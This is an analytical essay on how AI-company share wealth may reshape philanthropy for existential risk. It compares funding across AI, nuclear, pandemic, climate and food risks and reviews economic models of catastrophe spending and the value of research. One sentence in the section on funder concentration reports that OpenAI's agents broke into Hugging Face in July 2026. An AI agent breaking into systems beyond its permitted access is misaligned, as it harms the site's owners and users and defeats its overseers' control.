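The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, starting from a set baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could make its first addition at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of the company would be worth about $42 billion. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so putting shares into it does not give them to an independent charity. Anthropic suggests that it might make large donations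 to non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching programme. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each share pledged by newer staff. Many participants will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction now and choose a charity later. The law sets no deadline for paying the money out.

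The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and owns about 26% of it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values this stake at about $130 billion, while figures from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, imply about $200 billion. The estimates probably differ because they use different valuations of OpenAI, $500 billion for the lower and about $770 billion for the higher. In October 2025, the foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against harm from AI, but did not say how it would divide the money.

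### How much could arrive each year

A common forecast is that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to philanthropy. It comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' share sales would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of it a year. News reports, such as *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), often credit the forecast to Coefficient, but Berger was restating Ransohoff's model. A blog post listed in CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) puts the annual increase at $37 billion to $100 billion.

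Berger discussed the forecast with the political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger found 10% a reasonable guess, but warned that the outcome depends on the value of two volatile companies and that nobody can tell how quickly the money will arrive. Reich pointed out that wealthy people have historically given only 1% to 1.5% a year. From $400 billion, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion. Private foundations in the United States must pay out 5% a year, which would be $20 billion. Reich also thought the forecast might be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to save their money.

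Even $40 billion would be less than a tenth of all charitable giving in the United States, and about as much as the US government cut from its foreign aid in 2025. But a small fraction of it would transform the field of existential risk. One per cent, or $400 million, is more than twelve times Ruhl's estimate of nuclear security funding after MacArthur left.

### Pledged, given and spent

None of the large Anthropic promises sets aside a sum for catastrophic risk. Canelakes lists the smaller amounts the company has committed to particular purposes: $200 million for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. These total less than 0.2% of the roughly $248 billion in the table. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to recipients including a food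 bank and a homeless shelter.

The funding that comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes this as policy spending. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political donations. Laws that limit dangerous AI systems could be an important form of mitigation, but the fund cannot use those shares to lobby for them.

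For now, most of the new money reaching the field comes from funders that existed before the share sale. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone and expects to commit over $1 billion for the whole year. In July it also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Commitments may take years to pay out, which is presumably why those to AI safety, GiveWell and biosecurity add up to more than the $2 billion that Smith reports for all of Coefficient's giving this year.

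Berger expects historically large increases in funding for AI safety, which is likely because many of the donors work on AI and think it is dangerous. But none of the $112 billion is committed to preventing catastrophes. Anthropic's founders could give all of it to global health and still keep their promise.

### What the other risks receive

The amounts below differ in scope. The AI figure covers only Coefficient's spending, while the nuclear figure covers all philanthropy, so the table understates the gap between AI and nuclear funding.

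| Area | Philanthropy per year |
|---|---|
| AI safety, Coefficient alone | over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Extreme pandemics, all donors | tens to low hundreds of millions |
| Nuclear security, all donors | about $32 million after MacArthur left |
| Extreme climate risks, all donors | under about $16 million |
| Resilient foods, main organisation | a few million at most |

The range for pandemics comes from Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*. Coefficient's biosecurity grants in 2026 put the current figure well above the low end of that range. Founders Pledge also estimates that unofficial talks between the United States and rival powers get $1 million to $4 million a year. Former officials and advisers use these talks to discuss dangers their governments may be unwilling to raise in public. Coefficient's AI safety commitments for August would fund the talks at that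 rate for at least 88 years.

Climate change as a whole is well funded, but *The State of the ARC, Fall 2026* (Martin, Elliott and van Osdol, 2026) estimates that less than 0.1% of climate philanthropy goes to extreme risks, such as the collapse of the ocean currents that warm northern Europe. The ClimateWorks Foundation put all climate philanthropy at roughly $9 billion to $16 billion in 2023, and the table's upper limit of $16 million is 0.1% of the higher figure. Martin and colleagues run a programme that raises money for work on extreme climate risks, so they have an interest in showing that it is neglected. Their estimate also leaves out spending on ordinary emissions cuts, which make the extreme outcomes less likely. If that spending is included, extreme climate risk gets far more than $16 million.

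Research on resilient foods depends heavily on the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has never had more than a few million dollars a year. If two or three donors lost interest, much of the research could stop.

AI now gets more than thirty times as much from Coefficient as nuclear security gets from all philanthropic funders combined. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The gap in funding is therefore much wider than the gap in estimated risk, but the right split also depends on how much each dollar would achieve. Governments already spend heavily on diplomacy and on keeping nuclear weapons secure, so philanthropists may reasonably see less need for their own money there.

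### When a few people choose

When one foundation provides most of the money, its staff largely decide which measures anybody tries. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the break-in. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise would not exist without philanthropy, and he is probably right. Governments have set up AI safety institutes but have had trouble keeping their staff.

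The same power can narrow a field. In 2019 the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Open Philanthropy's large grants were drawing experienced researchers towards extreme pandemics, which she considered very unlikely, and away from other biological threats. Researchers may also avoid criticising a funder. When *Democratising Risk* came out in 2021, Cremer wrote that some colleagues had feared that she, Kemp and their institutions would lose funding from effective altruist donors. This is one person's account, and she and Kemp did publish the paper. It would be hard to find out how many researchers have withheld criticism.

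Suppose a measure is useful but unusual, and any one funder has a 30% chance of recognising its value and funding it. If five funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one will fund it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five read the same reports and trust the same advisers, the chance falls back towards 30%. Having more independent funders also makes it more likely that a dangerous project gets money. If each has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing it, the chance that at least one of five will do so is about 23%. Having several independent funders therefore helps most with measures that can do little harm, such as research on crops.

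Smaller funders add some variety, but their budgets are very small. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for many people's first work on existential risk, made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total from 2017 until it closed this year. Coefficient committed ten times that amount to AI safety in August. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a replacement that starts with about $1 million and covers only AI. Longview Philanthropy, a larger organization that advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

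The new wealth could make funding less concentrated. Berger expects well under half of the new donors to follow organisations like Coefficient, and about half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions. But Reich thinks that Silicon Valley donors want to give effectively and within their lifetimes, without employing a large staff. The easiest way to do this is to give the money to an organisation that already has the staff, and Coefficient is an obvious choice.

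### Share prices and conflicts of interest

Thousands of new donors would hold many different opinions, but most of their money would depend on the price of the same shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price in October. At the offer price, the same pledge was worth $112 billion. By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That would make the pledge worth about $162 billion, about double the October estimate, although the founders had not pledged any more shares. A $10 change in the share price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $8.5 billion, roughly what Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014.

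Stan's argument that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" overstates the current situation. Redwood got its grant a year before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. But the description will become more accurate as the new donors begin to give.

The link between AI share prices and funding has one advantage for AI risk. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and more safety money should arrive when people need it most. If progress stalls, there will be less money but also less danger. However, if an accident or a strict new law makes the shares fall, funding would shrink when outside researchers have most to do. The link has no advantage for nuclear war or famine. A fall in AI share prices could end a grant for research on feeding people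 after a volcanic eruption, even though the risk of an eruption is unchanged.

FTX is an imperfect precedent because it collapsed through fraud, but it showed what happens when grantees plan around wealth held in one volatile asset. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes no non-profit that is counting on the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

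Donors whose money is in AI shares also have a financial interest in which measures they support. A successful campaign to stop companies from training more powerful models could destroy much of the wealth that paid for it, whereas a grant to make those models more reliable could raise the value of the shares. This can affect even donors who are not cynical. People who have built AI systems for a living are likely to believe sincerely that the best answer is to build them more safely.

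Coefficient has closer ties to Anthropic than most funders do. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient and sits on its board, joined the company in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

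That step removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves another. If the non-profit uses the shares for grants, the causes that Moskovitz and Tuna care about will still do better when Anthropic does. Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets, announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive some of Coefficient's future gains from such investments. Anyone at Coefficient who recommended a measure that would hurt AI companies might then reduce the number of mosquito nets that children receive, and wanting to avoid that can bias a decision as much as a selfish motive can.

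Founders Pledge cites its independence as a reason for donors to use it, and offers to act where the largest funders' money is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people. This is partly a sales pitch, but a grant for talks between rival governments or for research critical of an AI company would be more useful from a donor with no AI shares than the same amount from Anthropic's staff.

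### Whether private donors should decide

Some critics object to the donors' power even when the donors have no conflict of interest. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gilded Giving 2026* that very rich people use philanthropy to decide public questions while being "accountable to almost no one". They calculate that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar the wealthiest donors give. The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism on other grounds. Olson reports that it has focused on the movement's more unusual ideas, such as comparing the value of infants' and adults' lives.

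Reich, who makes the argument most carefully, calls large-scale philanthropy "the direction of private assets toward public influence" and thinks the public should scrutinise it like any other form of power. But he also thinks donors have a proper role in paying for long experiments that governments would not risk, then asking elected legislatures to expand the ones that work.

Berger replied that a large donation is much like a small one, because both express the giver's idea of a better world, and that Reich's standard leaves people too little freedom. His more persuasive argument is that many of those who most need help have little influence over elections or markets. People who would benefit from a malaria vaccine cannot vote in American elections and have little money to attract drug companies. The same is true of people not yet born, who would lose most from extinction.

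This is a good argument for letting donors pay for things that governments neglect, but it does not show that donors should choose for the people who would bear the risks. A foundation that pays for research on frost-resistant crops imposes almost nothing on anyone, so there is little reason to make it seek public approval first. But Reich's condition seems right for measures such as mass surveillance or asteroid deflection, and it would be needed even if the donor owned no shares.

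## Whether small funding means that more money would do much good

Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over thirty times as much to AI safety this year as all philanthropists give to nuclear security. Many donors, especially effective altruists, would see that gap as a reason to give their next dollar to nuclear security. They reason that the problem is large and that funders take a field's best opportunities first. So a field with little money should still have excellent ones left, and the next dollar there should do an unusual amount of good.

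The claim that more money would do much good is about marginal value, which is the good done by the next unit of money, rather than the average good done by each unit so far. A field can have an excellent record and still have no good use for more money.

### The arithmetic of neglect

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, or a given share of it. Tractability is how large a share a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives relative to its size, and it enters the arithmetic as the percentage increase that one extra dollar represents. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar:

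(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

To get a number out of this, people need to assume how quickly the opportunities get worse. A common choice is the logarithmic model, in which every doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem:

total good = *k* × ln(total spending)

*k* stands for the problem's size and tractability. Adding $1 million to a field with $10 million gains *k* × ln(11 ÷ 10), or 0.0953*k*. Adding it to a field with $1 billion gains *k* × ln(1,001 ÷ 1,000), or 0.0010*k*. If *k* is the same for both, the money does about 95 times as much good in the field with less funding.

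Funding is rarely the only difference between two risks. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both groups of forecasters thought extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Suppose that, at equal budgets, the next dollar would therefore do five times as much good in AI, and that the good it does falls in proportion to the budget. With budgets of $1 billion for AI and $32 million for nuclear security, the next dollar still does about six times as much good in nuclear security. But those budgets leave out government spending. Once total spending on preventing nuclear war passes $200 million a year, AI becomes the better choice. Governments almost certainly spend more than that on diplomacy and safeguards that make nuclear war less likely. The ranking depends on how much of that spending a donor should count, which is a matter of judgement.

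The assumption that donors take the best opportunities first is also doubtful, because they can choose only from those they have noticed, and new ones keep appearing. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a summary of more than 25 conversations in early 2024, reported that good opportunities in AI safety had multiplied while donors had become poorer, so the next grant would do more good than before even though the field had grown. Its author also thought that grants often differ more than tenfold in cost-effectiveness. If so, a well-chosen grant in a crowded field can easily do more good than a poorly chosen one in a field with little funding.

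### Measures that need a large sum

In the logarithmic model, the value of the next dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero. A problem with no funding would therefore always be the top priority, which is absurd. The model is least believable for the very small fields where donors most want to use it.

Some measures do almost nothing until they receive a large sum. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a plan for a national observatory that would test American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. A donor could pay for a pilot in a few cities, which might show that the method works but would probably miss an outbreak that began elsewhere.

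If a measure costs $100 million and is useless until fully funded, the value of an extra $1 million depends on how much other donors give. If they will certainly give $20 million and no more, the extra $1 million is wasted. If their gifts are equally likely to total anything between $50 million and $150 million, it has a 1% chance of completing the sum. That is 1% of the benefit for 1% of the cost, a fair return but not an unusually good one. When a measure needs a large sum before it works, a lack of other funding is therefore a bad sign for a small donor, though not for one who can pay the whole $100 million.

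### Neglected for a reason

Low funding can mean that informed people looked at a problem and found no way to make progress on it. For example, nobody spends money on stopping stars from exploding, and nobody should, because there is nothing useful to spend it on.

Funding can also be small for reasons unrelated to whether a measure works. Governments neglect some measures because most of the benefit would go to foreigners or to people not yet born. The MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security is a mixed case, because its evaluators' verdict is evidence against the strategy they reviewed but not against the other work that lost its funding.

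The case for funding neglected problems can hold even if most of them are hopeless. Suppose nine in ten problems with $10 million budgets are hopeless, and the tenth is as tractable as a problem with $1 billion. A dollar given to one of the small fields at random would still do nine or ten times as much good on average. This calculation relies on the logarithmic model, with all its faults, but it shows that merely suspecting a neglected field is hopeless is not enough reason to dismiss it. A donor would do better to find out why others have not funded it. However, the people behind the 2024 conversations said that especially neglected measures had become harder to identify.

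### People, organisations and ideas

Absorptive capacity is how much new money a field can spend well, given its people, organisations and ideas. In 2026, AI safety funders argued about whether their field was reaching this limit.

The most obvious shortage is of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (March 2026), Julian Hazell estimated that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they split $1 billion a year evenly, each would direct $17 million to $33 million. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient staff, many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. Filling them meant working out what was missing and finding someone to build it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging incoming proposals. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up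 staff for this work.

Employers have good reason to stress a shortage in a job advertisement. *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy, but it was published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient. Still, closing a funding programme is a real sacrifice, and Coefficient also extended its application deadline to 24 May because too few people had applied.

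More grantmakers would not help if they had nothing worth funding. Favaloro, who handled technical AI safety grants at Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy), wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. *What's wrong with grantmaking* attributes part of this shortage to the application process. Applicants have to diagnose what the field lacks, design a project and carry it out, and few people are good at all three. A funder could instead pay specialists to diagnose the need and design the project, and then look only for someone able to run it.

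Founders are scarce too. Coefficient's staff think that grantmakers can produce more of them by spending more time searching, and say that much of their success so far has come from outside their own networks. If they are right, the shortages of people and organisations are partly the same problem. But Sharp reported in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* on 2 December 2026 that funders with new AI wealth were looking to non-profits for skilled staff and offering far more than the non-profits could pay. A charity that loses its programme director to a foundation may be less able to use the foundation's grant.

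*We need unhobbled donors* takes the other side, arguing that money is still arriving too slowly and that some of what it can buy in 2026 will be unavailable by 2028. One of its examples was the 2026 American midterm elections, which are now over. The two sides are less opposed than they sound, because a field can have more money promised than it can spend well and still be short of donors who will decide within a week.

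Scarce staff time also helps explain why small fields stay small. When a commenter on the 2024 summary asked why Open Philanthropy did not double the funding for nuclear security, its author replied that small grants in an unfamiliar area use up time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. Suppose a $500,000 nuclear grant and a $10 million AI grant each take a month to assess. The nuclear grant has to do 20 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the month. A funder with plenty of money and few staff can therefore reasonably pass up a grant that would do more good per dollar, and a smaller donor with time to spare can fund it.

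Nuclear security may also be able to absorb money faster than one would expect from its budget. Until the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding the field, it had the people and organisations to spend about $15 million a year more than it gets now. Some of those people will have moved on, and the longer the funding gap lasts, the more of them a new funder would have to replace.

### Why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

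The calculations so far treat each problem in isolation. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this approach fails when the measures are large enough to affect the whole economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless someone averts them. Each would halve consumption (what people have to live on). Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. The harm in each period is 1 ÷ consumption, so each further loss does more harm than the one before.

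| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

The best policy is to avert one of the two catastrophes and accept the other, even though they are identical. Each measure looks worthwhile on its own, because people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one catastrophe and doing so costs 35%. But after paying for the first, they are poorer and have less to protect, so they would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the second.

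In the general version, each catastrophe *i* has a benefit of averting it, *B*, and a cost, *K*, both measured in welfare. Benefits add up but costs multiply, and the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that gives the highest value of

(1 + sum of the *B*s) ÷ product of the (1 + *K*)s

If averting one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25, then averting the first alone scores 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. That is higher than the score for averting either of the others alone. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the two smaller ones scores highest, at 1.41. Someone who started with the top-ranked catastrophe and worked down the list would miss this combination.

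Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven dangers, using numbers that they call speculative. Under this rule, a society with moderate aversion to large losses should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With strong aversion, for the same dangers, it should also avert the climate catastrophe, because that is unlikely but very severe, and should no longer avert bioterrorism or storms.

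Most donors can ignore this effect, because it disappears when the measures are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. A $50 million programme makes no noticeable difference to what anyone consumes. The effect also disappears under the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. It matters for governments considering very large sacrifices. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020), a follow-up that adds deaths to the model, finds that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. A government cannot set its budget by adding several figures like that together.

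### Small compared with what?

The fact that funding for existential risk mitigation is small compared with the ice cream market does not mean that anyone should spend more. A better benchmark is what people would pay to be safer, which governments already estimate when they decide on road barriers and air pollution rules.

Shulman and Thornley apply the standard American method to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Drawing mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%. They list measures the US government could take, including vaccines, the pathogen observatory and AI safety research, and expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over the decade.

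The estimate assumes that the listed measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If one occurred, an American's chance of dying would be at least 5 in 9, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost of the measures. The calculation gives no value to future generations, and about 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

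The decisive assumption is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This illustrates the number but isn't evidence for it. However, the measures would pay for themselves with a reduction of just 0.062 points, or about a thirtieth of the risk, and Shulman and Thornley used cautious values elsewhere. Their best guess of 0.5 points is much bolder, since it would remove more than a quarter of the risk.

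Assessing the measures together hides how much each one reduces the risk. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biological threats, although AI is the largest of the three risks by Ord's estimates. The biological measures do have a separate justification. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This still assumes that the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, but the 1% is based on how often bad pandemics have happened.

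The list also roughly shows which fields are short of money. It allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, or $1 billion a year, and Coefficient alone expects to commit that much in 2026. It allows $80 million a year for the body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, over fifty times the budget Ord reported.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, arrives at far larger sums for AI. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in about ten years and values an American life at $10 million. Jones also assumes that half of the risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In a March 2025 draft, the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions,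 the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In both the draft and the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

The draft's main figure is inconsistent with its own inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers a person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from the units, because the model values a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as if it were one. With consistent units, the first dollar spent would return about 40 cents, and the best policy under the starting assumptions would be to spend nothing.

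Heavy spending could still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. If the risk were 5%, the first dollar spent would return about two dollars. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI, depending on the wording. Even with the draft's generous accounting, the best choice in a third of the simulations was to spend nothing, mostly because those simulations combined a low risk with ineffective spending.

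Jones's result also depends decisively on how much a dollar is assumed to achieve, and the two analyses differ widely on this. For $1 billion, Shulman and Thornley's list would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 400,000. The first $1 billion in Jones's model would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8 million, a twentieth as much. Neither figure is based on measurements. Both analyses show convincingly that people would pay a great deal to be safer, but they cannot show that the money would reduce risk as much as they assume.

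### When a high risk makes mitigation less valuable

Shulman and Thornley count only people's interest in staying alive. Many existential risk researchers also count the value of the distant future, and assume that reducing the risk is more valuable when the risk is higher. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it is often less valuable.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

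*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999. If a programme lowers this century's risk by one percentage point and leaves later risks unchanged, it gains 0.01 × *v* ÷ *r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the original risk per century. That is a twentieth of a century's value if the risk was 20%, and half a century's value if it was 2%. The same reduction is worth a tenth as much in the more dangerous world because humanity would probably not survive long afterwards anyway.

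If the programme instead removes a fixed proportion of the risk, its value doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life for all of humanity, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. That is still a huge amount of good, but it is limited. With today's population, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth about ten months of one person's life, so it could not outweigh ordinary charity.

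Even in more optimistic versions of the model, reducing risk is worth fairly little when risk is high. A programme that lowered the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56 of a century at a 20% risk per century. If the value of each century grew with the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 4.5 centuries at a 20% risk but almost 50,000 at 0.2%.

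Someone who thinks the risk is high now can avoid this conclusion if they also think it will soon fall. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, it is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short dangerous period weak. He considers hopes that humanity will become wiser vague, and he objects that an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety treats consumption as the source of danger, when most researchers blame new technology. But he sets aside a suggestion that many of his opponents rely on, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks.

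Thorstad's argument therefore depends on high risk lasting for many centuries, and nobody knows whether it will. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that it would be overconfident to rule out very long survival. As in Tarsney's model, even a modest chance that the yearly risk is very low greatly raises the future's expected value.

Martin and Pindyck found that other dangers make it more valuable to avert a catastrophe, because people in their model survive the other catastrophes but are poorer, and so value what they have left more highly. Thorstad finds that other dangers make it less valuable, because the next catastrophe in that model leaves nobody to benefit.

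Thorstad's argument matters to a donor choosing between preventing extinction and buying mosquito nets, but not to one choosing between two ways of preventing extinction this century, since both would preserve a future of the same value. It also doesn't weaken Shulman and Thornley's case, because people alive today have the same reason to avoid being killed however long humanity would have lasted.

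## Whether to pay for research first or act now

Shulman and Thornley, like Jones, had to assume how much risk a dollar removes, because nobody has measured it. A funder could respond by paying for studies before paying for mitigation. Bostrom suggested in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk might be to fund analysis of many risks and of possible ways to reduce them.

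### Bostrom's case for research

Bostrom does not argue for the suggestion step by step, but it seems to depend on four premises:

- The largest risks come from future technologies and are many years away, so there is time to study them.
- People understand these risks poorly and few academics work on them, so early research should teach a lot for its cost.
- Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so people have to get their precautions right the first time.
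- The findings will guide much larger spending later.

He leaves the last premise unstated, but the conclusion depends on it, because an analysis that nobody acts on removes no risk. He also makes exceptions for some smaller risks that people could already act against, for example by defending against asteroids or building up reserves.

The first premise has weakened the most over time, at least for AI. Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, gives about a 1 in 5 chance that "transformative" AI will arrive within five years. Ord means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. For risks that could arrive this soon, the third premise also counts against waiting, since a study that ends after the catastrophe can't help prevent it.

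Bostrom worried that new research money would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. That has only partly happened. AI, one of the subjects he feared researchers would neglect, now accounts for about a quarter of the field's papers.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. Decision analysts express it either as the expected gain or as the most a decision-maker should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites work on these measures from 1959 to 1967. In Baum's example, research shows that a $20 million project would reduce a risk by as much as a $25 million one, so the research is worth $5 million, even if it cost much less.

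The calculation is harder when nobody knows whether a measure works. Suppose measure A is certain to remove 1 unit of risk, while measure B has a 30% chance of removing 5 units and a 70% chance of adding 1. On average B removes 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 units, so a funder who has to choose today should choose A.

After a perfect study, the funder would know whether B works. The funder would then choose B 30% of the time and A otherwise, removing 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 units on average. If the benefit is proportional to spending, the funder could spend up to 1 − 1/2.2, or about 55%, of the budget on the study and still do as well as by choosing A immediately.

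A more realistic study might be right 70% of the time. It would favour B 42% of the time, and half of those results would be wrong. After such a result, B would still remove 2 units on average, twice as much as A, so the funder should switch. In the other 58% of cases the funder would stay with A. The average reduction is 0.42 × 2 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.42 units, and the most the funder should spend on the study falls to about 30% of the budget.

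| | Risk removed, before paying for the study | Most to spend on the study | Risk removed if waiting halves the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | 1 | – | no wait |
| Perfect study | 2.2 | 55% of budget | 1.1 |
| Study that is right 70% of the time | 1.42 | 30% of budget | 0.71 |

If waiting halves the benefit, the imperfect study isn't worth doing even if it is free, and the perfect study is worth doing only if it costs less than about 9% of the budget.

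Research is also worthless if it could not change the choice. In this example, a study that was right less than about 54% of the time would never make B look better than A. In the earlier comparison between AI and asteroids, the AI programme was so far ahead that better figures on asteroids would have been worth little. The choice between reducing the risk from nuclear war and from engineered pathogens depended on whose estimates were right, so better estimates could be worth a great deal.

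The funder also has to believe the result. If there is only a 50% chance that the funder will trust the 70% study enough to act on it, the expected gain halves, and the most it is worth spending on the study falls to about 17% of the budget. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument hardly changed anyone's view of extinction risk. New evidence might be more persuasive, but a funder should ask in advance what result would change its mind.

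Many funders can keep acting while they wait for research. A foundation with the same budget every year for ten years could spend 5% of the first year's money on the 70% study and the rest on A. If the study took a year, the foundation would remove about 13.7 units of risk over the decade, compared with 10 without the study. Choosing between research and action is much harder when an opportunity, such as a treaty negotiation, comes only once.

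### Asteroids, comets and nuclear war

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, calculated the value of perfect information for a choice between two real measures: a $7.5 billion programme to track and redirect asteroids, and a year's food for everyone on Earth, at about $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumed that the food would reduce the risk of global catastrophe from asteroids, comets and nuclear war by between 10% and 90%, and that the tracking programme would reduce only the risk from easily visible objects, by a proportion in the same range.

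| | Counting nuclear war | Leaving nuclear war out |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that looks more cost-effective | Food stocks | Asteroid programme |
| Chance that it really is | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Barrett presents these figures as an illustration, and real research would be worth less because it is never perfect. The $2 billion is a large sum for research but only about 0.1% of the price of the food, far below the 55% in the simpler example. The right share of a budget to spend on research therefore varies from case to case.

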